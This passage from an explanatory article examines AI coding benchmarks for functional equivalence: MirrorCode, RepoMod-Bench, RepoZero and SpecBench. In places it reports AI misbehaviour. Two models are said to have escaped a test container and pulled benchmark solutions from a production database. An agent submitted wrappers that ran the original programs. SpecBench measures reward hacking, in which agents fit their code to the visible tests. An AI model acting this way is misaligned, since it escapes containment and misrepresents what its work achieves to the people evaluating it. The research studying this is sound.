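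This is good evidence that the models were not copying memorized code line by line. It is weaker evidence against memorization in general, because a model that has memorized how the original works can use that knowledge in any language. Like the 2023 contamination check on Claude 2, it also comes from a time when models solved too few tasks to have been recalling many complete solutions. Vetto argues that a model that has seen a program's code cannot necessarily retrieve it from the program's behaviour alone. That may be less true of the models that now resolve tasks.

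As with SWE-bench, a copied solution is no less equivalent to the original program, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have written the program without copying.

### Shorter programs with longer functions

Because the agents design everything themselves, their code often looks very different from the original. Yang and colleagues compared the two in the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median rebuild had 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. For the four models examined in detail, the median number of functions was 10% to 29% of the original's, and the average function was 8% to 62% longer.

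GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step and rarely changed it afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its programs gradually, and its largest single step usually contributed less than half of the final code.

None of this counts against functional equivalence, which concerns only behaviour. For example, GPT-5.5 solved one task in both C and Python, and both versions passed every test even though their code must have looked very different.

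When a rebuilt program is much shorter than the original, some of the difference comes from the language, since a task often takes fewer lines in Python than in C. But a program that passes 75% of the tests may also be shorter because it lacks features. Even one that passes every test might omit features the tests don't cover, as could happen with doxygen. A tester can't tell from the number of lines whether code is concise or incomplete, and would have to run the program on more inputs to find out.

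ProgramBench does not grade the code's structure, which also matters to anyone who has to maintain the program. A single file with a few long functions is probably harder to change safely than a well-organised project, and METR's maintainers rejected many working patches over code quality.

### Speed and memory

Because ProgramBench doesn't score running time or memory use, a rebuild can pass every test and still fail to serve the original's purpose. One task is pigz, which was written to compress files in the gzip format faster by spreading the work over several processor cores. A rebuild that used only one core could produce the same files and pass the same tests, but it would lack the speed advantage that gives people a reason to use pigz instead of gzip.

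An earlier project produced a large program with this kind of weakness. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how a team of agents had written a C *compiler*, which turns C source code into an executable program. John Yang, ProgramBench's lead author, calls the project a "meaningful inspiration" in an interview with Snorkel AI. The agents' compiler, about 100,000 lines long, could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is a demanding test of whether it handles C correctly. But even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than the established compiler GCC does with its optimisations off.

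A compiler can be slow itself, and it can also generate slow programs. ProgramBench includes a small C compiler, tinycc. A behavioural test for it might compile a short program, run the result and check what it prints. The printed text would be the same even if the rebuilt compiler generated code that ran ten times slower.

Differences in speed and memory use can also lead to differences in output. Suppose a text-search program reads a file line by line, but its rebuild loads the whole file into memory first. Both print the same matches for a file of a few kilobytes, but the rebuild may crash on a log file larger than the computer's memory, while the original still prints its matches. The two programs would then not be equivalent even by ProgramBench's standard of printed output and exit codes, but a test suite of small files would not detect the difference.

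## MirrorCode: exact reimplementation with a large budget

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved none of ProgramBench's 200 tasks in May 2026. A month earlier, the same model had rebuilt almost every program of up to about 16,000 lines in preliminary results from MirrorCode, a very similar benchmark by Epoch AI and METR. Epoch AI announced the full version of MirrorCode on 26 June (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Like ProgramBench, MirrorCode lets an agent run a program but not read its source code, and the agent must write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent has no internet access. The 25 target programs include everyday command-line utilities, bioinformatics software, language interpreters, and cryptography and compression tools. They range from small programs such as uuid, which every tested model rebuilds reliably, to pkl, a 61,000-line program that processes a configuration language from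 Apple.

### What the agent receives and what earns a point

The agent starts with the executable, the program's documentation and a set of example tests. Epoch AI describes the three together as "a precise specification". The examples also clarify the scope of the task when a program has features that MirrorCode doesn't test. At any point, the agent can run a tool that grades its code on the visible tests, and then continue working. It must write its code in a specified language, one of six.

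Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Some come from the original project's test suite, some come from real-world data, and some were generated with the help of a language model. On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden. The task counts as solved only if the agent's program passes every test, visible and hidden.

To pass a test, the new program has to print exactly the same text as the original, both in its normal output and in its error messages. This text is the observable result, obs. A single misplaced space fails the test, whereas some ProgramBench tests look only for a certain word in the output.

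For grading, a script copies the agent's code to a separate container without the original program, so an agent can't pass by submitting code that calls the original. Epoch AI also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. That result covers only the models tested, and containers have failed elsewhere. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and took solutions to a different benchmark from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

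### How hidden tests expose stored answers

A program could pass all the visible tests by storing their expected outputs. It would fail the hidden tests, which use other inputs.

One of MirrorCode's smaller targets is `cal`, which prints calendars. To illustrate what different hidden tests can detect, suppose the visible tests ask for February 2023 and February 2024, and the hidden tests ask for February in three other years. Traditional versions of `cal` follow Britain's change of calendar in 1752, so they treat every fourth year before then as a leap year, including 1700. The table gives the number of days each program would print.

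| February of | `cal` | Stored answers | Leap year if divisible by 4 | Modern leap-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (visible) | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2024 (visible) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2028 (hidden) | 29 | nothing | 29 | 29 |
| 2100 (hidden) | 28 | nothing | 29 | 28 |
| 1700 (hidden) | 29 | nothing | 29 | 28 |

Any of the three hidden tests would catch the program with stored answers. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four would pass the test for 2028, so the test for 2100 is needed to catch it. A program with the modern rule is correct by today's calendar but isn't equivalent to `cal`, and only a year such as 1700 shows the difference. An agent could discover this by running the original program for February 1700, if it thought to do so.

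Almost any hidden test with a new input can therefore expose a program that only stores a list of answers, but it takes a well-chosen input to expose one whose general rule is slightly wrong.

Stored answers also affect how to read partial scores. On an average target, a program that contained nothing except the answers to the visible tests would pass 66% of all tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that models typically pass 90% or more of the tests even when they fail to rebuild a program completely. If a program passes every visible test and 90% of the total, its pass rate on the hidden tests is only

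(90 − 66) / 34 ≈ 71%

The overall share of tests passed can't by itself rule out a large gap between results on the hidden and visible tests. The agents may well have passed more of the hidden tests and fewer of the visible ones.

### gotree and its one failing test

The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for *phylogenetic trees*, which are diagrams of how species or virus strains descended from common ancestors. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

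At 40 hours a week, that estimate amounts to 80 to 680 hours of work, or 6 to 49 times as long as the model took. The range is wide because nobody measured the time. Tom Adamczewski, the Epoch AI engineer who led the work on MirrorCode, said on the organization's podcast that such figures are guesses and that "we don't have data on this". He gave a similar estimate of several weeks for another target of about 16,000 lines and called it extremely speculative.

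The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They failed one edge case for a rarely used command that changes the dates attached to a tree.

The new program is therefore not equivalent to gotree on any domain D that contains this input. The two might be equivalent on a domain that leaves out the date command. The 2,000 passing tests are evidence for this but can't prove it.

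The hidden tests are stronger evidence than the visible ones, which the agent could work towards. If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, about 680 of its 2,001 tests were hidden, and the failed test was probably among them. The 3/n rule from the first section applies only when every test passes, but with one failure in n tests, the same reasoning puts the rate of disagreement below about 4.7/n, or 0.7% for 680 tests. The hidden tests aren't a random sample of real use, as this bound requires, although the real-world data among them probably brings them closer to one than tests written to reach every line of code.

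An edge-case test usually represents a group of similar inputs, so a laboratory that runs the date command on every tree might encounter the fault often. A biologist who never works with dates would not notice it.

Under Epoch AI's scoring rule, the gotree run is a failure because one test failed. In its description of the benchmark, Epoch AI nevertheless writes that Opus 4.7 "solved" the task, and explains in a note that it considers the result near-perfect because it covers essentially all the functions in scope. That is a fair way to describe how much software the model can build, but it is a weaker standard than the leaderboard's, where a program must pass every test to count as solved.

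Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400, and the best versions apparently all failed the same test. Separate attempts in different languages are unlikely to fail in the same place by chance. More likely, nothing in the documentation or the visible tests gives an agent a reason to try that input. Further attempts would then tend to fail in the same way, and comparing the rebuilt versions might not reveal the fault, because they could all produce the same wrong output.

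### What remains unsolved

By the release in June, at least one run had passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs.

| Best result by any model | Programs |
|---|---|
| Every test passed | 17 |
| More than 99% of tests passed | 4, including gotree |
| 99% or less | 4 |

Models did worst on ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and formats it. They also did badly on giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, which verifies where emails come from. These three are probably among the four programs in the last row.

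The nature of these programs suggests some reasons. Ruff applies many separate rules, and an agent has to get each one right. A mathematics package may have several ways to write the same answer. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal for every x, but a test that compares text accepts only the form that the original prints. Such a test would be too strict for someone doing algebra, but it is a fair test of equivalence if obs is the printed text and the agent knows from the start that its text must match.

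Clark quotes the developers as writing that Opus 4.7 "reimplemented pkl", while The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large programs. These statements could both be true, since the developers also describe gotree as successfully reimplemented and may be counting a near-perfect version of pkl in the same way.

Line count is only a rough guide to difficulty. The target qsv_select selects and reorders columns in a table, yet it is listed at 87,000 lines, more than pkl. Its name suggests that it is one command from a larger toolkit, in which case much of that code is irrelevant to the task. Gotree may also be easier than its size implies. Its 16,000 lines average 400 for each of its 40 commands, and some readers of the preliminary results suspected that it was closer to a collection of small programs than to a single large one.

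### Scores and the leaderboard

At release, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 had 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 32%. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and reimplemented only simpler programs, such as the calendar.

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, two of which are private. A model has to rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Ada is much less common, so models have seen less code in it. A model gets three attempts at each of the 30 resulting tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

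Claude Fable 5's score was 64% in August 2026. The leaderboard averages over all attempts, so this corresponds to about 58 perfect runs out of 90. The model can't necessarily rebuild 64% of the programs every time, because it may succeed on a program in one attempt and fail in the next.

The June scores aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. The June scores include the small programs, which raises them, but most attempts had a budget of only one billion tokens, which may have lowered them.

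### How much the budget matters

Epoch AI argues that many coding benchmarks give models too small a budget, often $1 to $10 per task even when the task would take a person weeks. The gotree run cost 25 times the upper end of that range. One run on one of the largest targets cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. The leaderboard's seven-day limit, though generous, would have cut that run short.

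Work on this scale depends on *compaction*, which shortens the record of an agent's work so that the agent can continue beyond the amount of text the model can process at once. Adamczewski said that models can work through many times that amount on precisely specified tasks because they can more or less track their progress.

In the April experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to rebuild pkl with a billion tokens, which cost about $550. The developers thought it might succeed with more tokens. By June, Opus 4.7 had rebuilt pkl at least nearly completely. But both the model and the budget for large programs had changed, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

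A larger budget also makes the benchmark expensive to run. At the April price, an attempt that used all 10 billion tokens would cost $5,500, and 90 such attempts would cost $495,000. Most attempts presumably use far less, and prices vary between models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

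A score is therefore incomplete without its budget. A model that fails with a small budget might have passed with a larger one. But a perfect result on the hidden tests is equally good evidence of equivalence whether it cost $10 or $2,600.

### Could the models have remembered the programs?

The targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs in which it found no such signs and failed to rebuild some in which it did.

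The first observation suggests that a model can succeed without remembering the code, and the second suggests that remembering it isn't enough. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results and expects the models to do similarly well on programs they have never seen, but says it can't rule out some contribution from memory.

This caution is justified because memorisation could raise the chance of success on every program and still produce the same pattern. The programs with signs of memorisation may also be larger or harder than the others, and the models might have done even worse on them without memorisation. A fairer comparison would match programs of similar difficulty.

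Two features of the benchmark limit simple copying. A model that remembers gotree's Go code has to translate it to produce an Ada version, although it can reuse the ideas. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which stops anyone from training a model on those tasks. If the private programs are open source like the rest, their original code may still be in the training data.

### Why the early results differed from ProgramBench's

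MirrorCode and ProgramBench have the same basic task and the same pass rule, but differ in what they give the agent.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | Documentation, with example tests to show the scope | The user documentation in the project, sometimes only a short introduction |
| **Visible tests** | About two-thirds of the tests | None |
| **Budget** | One billion tokens for most programs in June, 10 billion on the leaderboard | 1,000 steps and six hours |
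| **Programs** | 25, with up to tens of thousands of lines | 200, with a median of 8,635 lines, up to FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter |
| **Language** | Set by the benchmark | Chosen by the agent |
| **Compared results** | Exact text of output and error messages | Output, exit code and files, with varying strictness |
| **Pass rule** | Every test | Every test |

Several of these differences can't explain the gap. Both benchmarks use the same pass rule, and MirrorCode compares the text more strictly. Program size doesn't explain the gap either, because Opus 4.6 rebuilt programs of up to 16,000 lines in MirrorCode but resolved none in ProgramBench, where more than half the programs are smaller than that.

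The visible tests are a more likely cause. ProgramBench's agents nearly always submitted their work before time ran out, so a longer limit alone would have changed little. Vetto notes that four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions studying the original programs, but they had to decide for themselves what to try and had no signal that their own programs were incomplete. In MirrorCode, an agent with unfinished work can see that it fails visible tests, so it has a reason to continue as well as the budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise completed far more libraries in NL2Repo-Bench when it could see the tests.

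In an online discussion in May, one of MirrorCode's developers said they suspected that the ProgramBench team had either failed to get the models to perform at their best or set tasks that were unfair or impossible. The developer added that the MirrorCode team had checked many things by hand to ensure task quality, and that doing the same for 200 programs would take enormous resources.

Several critics argued that ProgramBench's tasks were impossible. One found that FFmpeg's documentation, like gomplate's, mainly refers readers to a website. Another pointed out that the agent that wrote the tests had read the source code, so it knew far more about each program than the agent that had to rebuild it. On this view, user documentation was never meant to serve as a specification, and a person given the same task would fail too.

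Unfair tests can't be the whole explanation, though. A few would be enough to prevent a perfect result, but Opus 4.6 passed only 52% of ProgramBench's tests on average, which suggests that its programs lacked whole features. Models have also since resolved some of the tasks.

One commenter argued instead that ProgramBench contains harder software. FFmpeg and the database program SQLite require professional skill in C, the commenter said, while most of MirrorCode's targets are routine, and Opus 4.6 had failed on pkl, the one target of comparable complexity. The developer replied that FFmpeg, SQLite and PHP are the hardest of the 200 programs, and that the models had failed even on the compact tools at the easy end of the range. This reply is persuasive about the score of zero, but the harder programs may still explain part of the difference in later scores.

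The same two people disagreed about `cal`. The commenter thought most second-year computer science students should be able to write a perfectly good version. The developer offered to bet that an average student could not match the original on all 1,365 of MirrorCode's tests in three days. The commenter answered that students should have as much time as they needed. They disagreed partly about what the task was, since a calendar program can be perfectly good without reproducing every space and error message of the original.

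No published experiment changes only one of these conditions. Giving agents two-thirds of ProgramBench's tests while keeping the programs, documentation and time limit the same would show how much of the gap comes from the visible tests.

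## RepoMod-Bench and RepoZero: reproducing a repository in another language

Companies sometimes move working software to another programming language, perhaps because few programmers still know the old one or because the new one prevents common memory errors. The new program has to replace the old one without disrupting the people and programs that rely on it. Unlike a bug fix, a translation should preserve what the program does, so functional equivalence is the stated goal and the old program serves as the reference implementation.

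### One test suite for two programs

A unit test for a Python function can't directly call the same function in Rust, so the tests would have to be translated along with the program, which could introduce mistakes. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing projects with a standard interface. Some are command-line tools and others are web services accessed over HTTP, so the same behavioural tests work for the original and the translation.

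The 21 projects contain 1.6 million lines of code in eight languages and range from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator. The researchers took the 11,616 tests from the projects' own test suites, converted them to a common format, and removed those that depend on a particular language or platform. The original program has to pass all the remaining tests. When a project already had a version in another language, they ran the tests on that version too, which can expose tests that are too strict.

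The agent gets the complete source code, an empty folder and four hours. It doesn't see the tests, so it can't write code that handles only the tested cases. However, the tests come from public projects, so models may have seen them in training. The agent also has internet access for installing packages, and some projects, such as the data-processing tool jq, already have a public version in the target language.

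Hidden tests don't stop every shortcut. In an early trial on ten projects, the agent Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five of the projects it had written a wrapper, a program that runs the original. A wrapper behaves exactly like the original, so no behavioural test can reject it, even though the old code is still in use. Li and colleagues then explicitly banned wrappers, and report that this ended the shortcuts.

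### Results by size

The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, Codex CLI with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with each model. Claude Code did best, passing 48.2% of the tests on average, and Codex CLI did worst, with 30.4%.

| Lines in the original | Projects | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 66.9% |
| About 50,000 or more | 12 | 15.3% |

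One of the 12 runs on small projects scored zero, which accounts for most of the shortfall in that group. The other 11 averaged 99.6%. Across all sizes, 15 of the 84 runs passed every test, and none of those 15 were on a project with more than 20,000 lines.

The low scores on large projects seem to come mainly from missing features. The agents worked for 16 to 39 minutes on average, far below the limit. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a 122,000-line website generator. For the task manager Taskwarrior, agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. But a nearly complete translation can also score low. One agent's version of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, failed 96% of the tests because its count was off by one.

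Some failures came from differences between the languages. Gitleaks searches code for passwords by matching text patterns, and Go and Rust don't support exactly the same pattern syntax. A pattern that works in one can fail or match the wrong text in the other. Li and colleagues describe such mismatches as genuine barriers to translation, but this one can be overcome. Both agents with Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 90% of the gitleaks tests, while the two with GPT-5.2 passed less than 6%.

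Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests newer models on a similar task. The models translate 30 command-line programs into four other languages each, and 10 programs from COBOL into Java. By late October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led, passing 69.8% of the hidden tests, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. The target language made little difference to the average score.

Complete translations were still rare. In an analysis that appears to predate the results of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to pass every test for any command-line task, and it did so for 6 of 120. GPT-6 Astra had a higher average but no perfect results. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark and revised the tests, so faulty tests may have prevented some perfect results.

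### RepoZero hides the library's source code

*RepoZero* (2026) has 600 tasks, some translating Python to JavaScript and the rest C++ to Rust. The agent sees a few sample tests and a script that calls functions from a library. It must rewrite the script in the new language and recreate the library functions the script needs. The instructions forbid it to read the library's source code, so it has to work out what each function does from its name and how the script uses it. In the C++ tasks, it can also run the compiled original.

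A language model wrote 60 sets of command-line inputs per script. The researchers ran the original on them and kept the successful cases, about 40 per script. The new program must print the same bytes as the original for each one. Because the failed cases were dropped, the tests provide little evidence of how the new library handles invalid input. Two libraries could pass the same tests even if one reports an error for a damaged file and the other returns a wrong answer.

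Because the language changes, an agent can't paste in the original code. The rules also forbid outside packages, which might contain a ready-made version, and grading takes place in an isolated sandbox. A model could still translate code it remembers, as it could in ProgramBench's different-language condition.

The strongest agents completely reproduced 30% to 55% of the scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 54.7% on the Python tasks. About 40% of the programs that ran printed output that differed from the original's.

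### Generating tests and repairing the code

The researchers also tried a method called Agentic Code-Test Evolution, which has the agent check its work in rounds:

1. The agent writes the new program.
2. A language model reads the original script and suggests five sets of inputs, including boundary values and likely errors. It doesn't predict the outputs, which presumably come from running the original.
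3. The new program runs on these inputs.
4. If it fails, the agent receives the error and repairs the existing code.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.1 on the Python tasks, in two scaffolds.

| Scaffold and measure | No repair | Up to one round | Up to two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, scripts fully reproduced | 26.1% | 36.2% | 42.9% |
| OpenHands, average share of tests passed | 46.1% | 61.4% | 61.6% |
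| Mini-SWE-Agent, scripts fully reproduced | 43.8% | 45.7% | 52.1% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, average share of tests passed | 65.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |

The second round hardly changed the average share of tests passed, but it raised the share of complete reproductions by more than six points in both scaffolds, probably by fixing the last few faults in programs that already passed nearly all their tests. The first round's gain of 1.9 points in Mini-SWE-Agent is smaller than the reported margin of error.

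*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) instead uses two opposing agents. One keeps adjusting a fuzzer to find inputs on which the C and Rust programs behave differently, and the other repairs the translation.

### A fault that appears only at 22

Suppose a Python program prints the factorial of n, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n, and an agent translates it line by line into JavaScript. Python's whole numbers can have any number of digits, but JavaScript's ordinary numbers keep only about 16 significant digits and are printed in scientific notation from 10^21 upwards.

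| n | Python prints | JavaScript prints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 2432902008176640000 | 2432902008176640000 |
| 21 | 51090942171709440000 | 51090942171709440000 |
| 22 | 1124000727777607680000 | 1.1240007277776077e+21 |

The two programs agree for every n from 0 to 21, because those factorials are either short or end in enough zeros. A test suite that stopped at n = 20 would accept the translation, although the translation is wrong for every n from 22 on. JavaScript's separate BigInt type would avoid the fault, but the agent has to realise that the program needs it.

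Whether the line for 22 counts as a failure depends on obs. RepoZero would reject it because the bytes differ. *Kaizen* (2026), a tool for testing translated scientific programs, allows small numerical differences because two correct programs can round differently. A grader with that tolerance would accept the JavaScript result, which would be reasonable for a weather model but not for a program whose output must be exact to every digit.

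Real translations contain similar faults. C's usual functions for reading a whole number accept `" 12"`, with a leading space, and read `3.14` as 3. Rust's standard conversion rejects both, so a program translated in the obvious way works on ordinary whole numbers but fails on inputs like these.

### Re-testing translations that had already passed

The original developers chose RepoMod-Bench's test inputs, and a language model chose RepoZero's. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, measured how much testing on inputs chosen in such ways can miss. The study re-tested the published output of eleven systems that translate C into Rust, from single functions to whole programs, though it didn't cover either benchmark.

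Hassnain ran the original and the translation on newly generated inputs and compared every output. The comparison left out *undefined behaviour*, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, where the C standard permits any result. No translation can be wrong in those cases, so those inputs don't belong in D.

All eleven systems had published faulty translations. The study found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of them caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the published check had never compared the original program with its translation on an input that would reveal the fault. There may be many more defects, because Hassnain's tests caught only 20% to 91% of planted faults, depending on the system.

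ACTOR, one of the systems, counted a translation as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. It had accepted 26 of the faulty translations, 14 of which differed from the original only in how they read numbers.

Another was Syzygy, whose translation of the compression library Zopfli had matched the original on a million random inputs. Hassnain found that the translation produces nothing for an empty file, while the original always writes a final block of data. The random inputs were all at least 10 characters long, so testing more of them would not have revealed this fault.

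### Sending agents to look for differences

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, built this kind of search into the grading. Their benchmark has 20 tasks that replace a project's language, framework, platform or build tools, and every submission goes through three stages:

- **Migration audit:** a language model checks whether the new technology has really replaced the old, which catches wrappers and untouched code.
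- **Behavioural tests:** the new version must pass every fixed test for its task. There are 130,118 in total, with expected results recorded from the originals.
- **Agentic verification:** six agents get the source code of both versions and an hour each to find a difference. They have to submit a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

Of 520 runs, 88 passed the first two stages. The agents then found differences in 60 of those (68%), with a median search time of 17 minutes.

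Seven of the tasks are translations into another language, and they had the lowest scores. Of 182 runs, 100 were genuine translations, 12 of these passed all the fixed tests, and only four survived the search. In one task, an agent translated a Go library for YAML, a format for settings files, into Zig. The original accepts a comma as the decimal separator in times, so it reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a date and time, but the Zig version treats this value as ordinary text. None of the fixed tests included such a comma.

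A search that finds no differences is stronger evidence of equivalence than passing the fixed tests, but the result depends on which agents do the searching. The two agents that used Claude Opus 5 each found differences in more than half of the 88 submissions, while the other four each found them in about a quarter. All six agents together found no differences in 28 submissions. Without the two stronger agents, that number would have been 46. A better model might find differences in some of the remaining 28.

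### Proving that a translation is right

*Heimdall* (2026) translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, from C into Rust. It accepts a translation only after a formal equivalence check, which treats inputs as symbols instead of trying particular values.

A formal check also needs testing. VERT, one of the systems Hassnain re-tested, used a tool called a model checker to compare small functions within fixed limits. But VERT passed 21 faulty translations, and in each case the check was set up so that it never reached the comparison. Of the 34 translation systems in Hassnain's survey, only Heimdall's check had been tested on translations known to be wrong.

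Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, go further and produce proofs that hold however long the programs run. Their tool, R2C2, compiles both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share. It then relates how the two programs store data. For example, a C array and a Rust vector have different layouts in memory but can represent the same list. An AI agent writes the proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent.

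The proof establishes *refinement*, which means that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also do:

behaviours(Rust) ⊆ behaviours(C)

Under refinement, the Rust program must match the C program on any input where the C program has only one possible behaviour, but it may do anything where the C program's behaviour is undefined. This suits translation better than strict equivalence, which would require the Rust program to reproduce even the undefined behaviour.

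R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct, found three that were wrong, and left 30 undecided. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it averaged 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation. The programs are small and have one public function each, although Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a small image-compression library.

Hong and colleagues chose agents over proofs because, they argue, a proof needs a shared definition of what code in both languages means, and none is available when a whole project changes language. R2C2 provides one for C and Rust by compiling both to LLVM IR. That doesn't directly help with Python and JavaScript, which don't normally compile to LLVM IR. A project like Taskwarrior, with 55,000 lines and dozens of commands, would also need a far larger proof than any of the 486.

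## SpecBench: the gap between visible and hidden tests

MirrorCode combines visible and hidden tests into one score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which the company Weco AI released in May 2026, scores them separately and treats the difference as its main result. It uses that difference to measure *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Reward hacking often arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If passing tests earns the reward, a model may learn to pass them in ways nobody intended. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that AI developers have begun to encounter this when training models on software tasks.

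### Single features in view, combinations hidden

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent writes a piece of systems software in C, Python or Go. The smallest is a JSON parser with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines. The largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The agent receives a specification, starter code with empty functions, and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run while it works. Each visible test checks one feature. The hidden tests, 93 per task on average, combine those features as a user would. The reference implementation passes both sets, so one program can satisfy all the tests.

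According to Zhao and colleagues, the hidden tests add no requirements, because the specification already states that people will use the features together. A program that meets the specification should therefore do equally well on both sets. They define the gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 percentage points. MirrorCode's hidden tests mainly use new inputs, whereas SpecBench's are also harder than the visible ones.

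### A query that fails although its parts work

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. Suppose a library keeps its late fees and its borrowers in two tables:

```
fees                  borrowers
name   amount         name   branch
Ana    5              Ana    North
Ben    5              Ben    South
Cho    10             Cho    North
```

`SELECT` picks columns, `JOIN` matches up the rows of two tables, and `GROUP BY` gathers rows that share a value. An agent writes separate code for each, and its program gives these results:

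| Test | Query | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | `SELECT amount FROM fees` | 5, 5, 10 | Correct |
| Visible | `SELECT amount, branch FROM fees JOIN borrowers USING (name)` | 5 North, 5 South, 10 North | Correct |
| Visible | `SELECT amount, COUNT(*) FROM fees GROUP BY amount` | 5 twice, 10 once | Correct |
| Hidden | `SELECT branch, SUM(amount) FROM fees JOIN borrowers USING (name) GROUP BY branch` | North 15, South 5 | Error: no column `branch` |

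The `GROUP BY` code looks for columns only in the first table, `fees`. That was enough to pass the visible test, but the code can't find `branch`, which comes from the other table. The program would work if the `JOIN` code passed its combined table to the `GROUP BY` code.

An agent in the study made this kind of mistake. Its database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

### Gaps across agents and program sizes

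Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several cheaper models. An outer program decided which version of the code the agent should develop next. It used one of three search strategies:

- **Linear** improves a single program step by step and submits the last version.
- **Autoresearch** works the same way but submits the version with the highest visible score.
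- **AIDE** develops several versions in parallel and usually continues from the one with the highest visible score.

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. No strategy was best for every agent. Codex had its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

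Stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which is a crude guide to programming skill. The models' visible scores were nearly the same, so someone who saw only those might choose a cheaper model without realising that its programs fail more often in use.

Gaps also grew with the size of the reference implementation. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. By that trend, it would be about 50 points larger for the operating system kernel than for the JSON parser:

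27 × log₁₀(110,000 / 1,500) ≈ 50

The trend is loose, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Size is also confounded with programming language, since seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines are in Python and none of the largest are. Still, the worst gap was 21 points on the tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

### More search and more tests

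Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every step. The typical gap never reached zero, and among the worst runs it often grew. This suggests that unfinished work is not the only cause, because more time should close a gap that comes only from unfinished work. With more steps, an agent can improve the program, but it can also find more ways to satisfy the visible tests alone.

An appendix to the SpecBench paper describes an earlier study in which the same researchers had agents speed up code for graphics processors. They counted a result as reward hacking if the code ran faster on its own but did not speed up the training of a full model. The share of these results rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some may have been genuine improvements, since a function that takes 1% of the training time can become much faster without noticeably shortening the total.

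The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of hacking. On the graphics code, two of the four versions of this review cut the rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two did not help. On a second set of problems, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Another possible remedy is to show the agent tests that combine features. For the SQL database, adding such tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement is about three more passes. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations are difficult to program. But if the visible score included the added tests, that difficulty should have lowered the visible score too and narrowed the gap. A gap that stayed wide would then suggest that the agents had fitted their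 code to particular tests.

### From separate parts to stored answers

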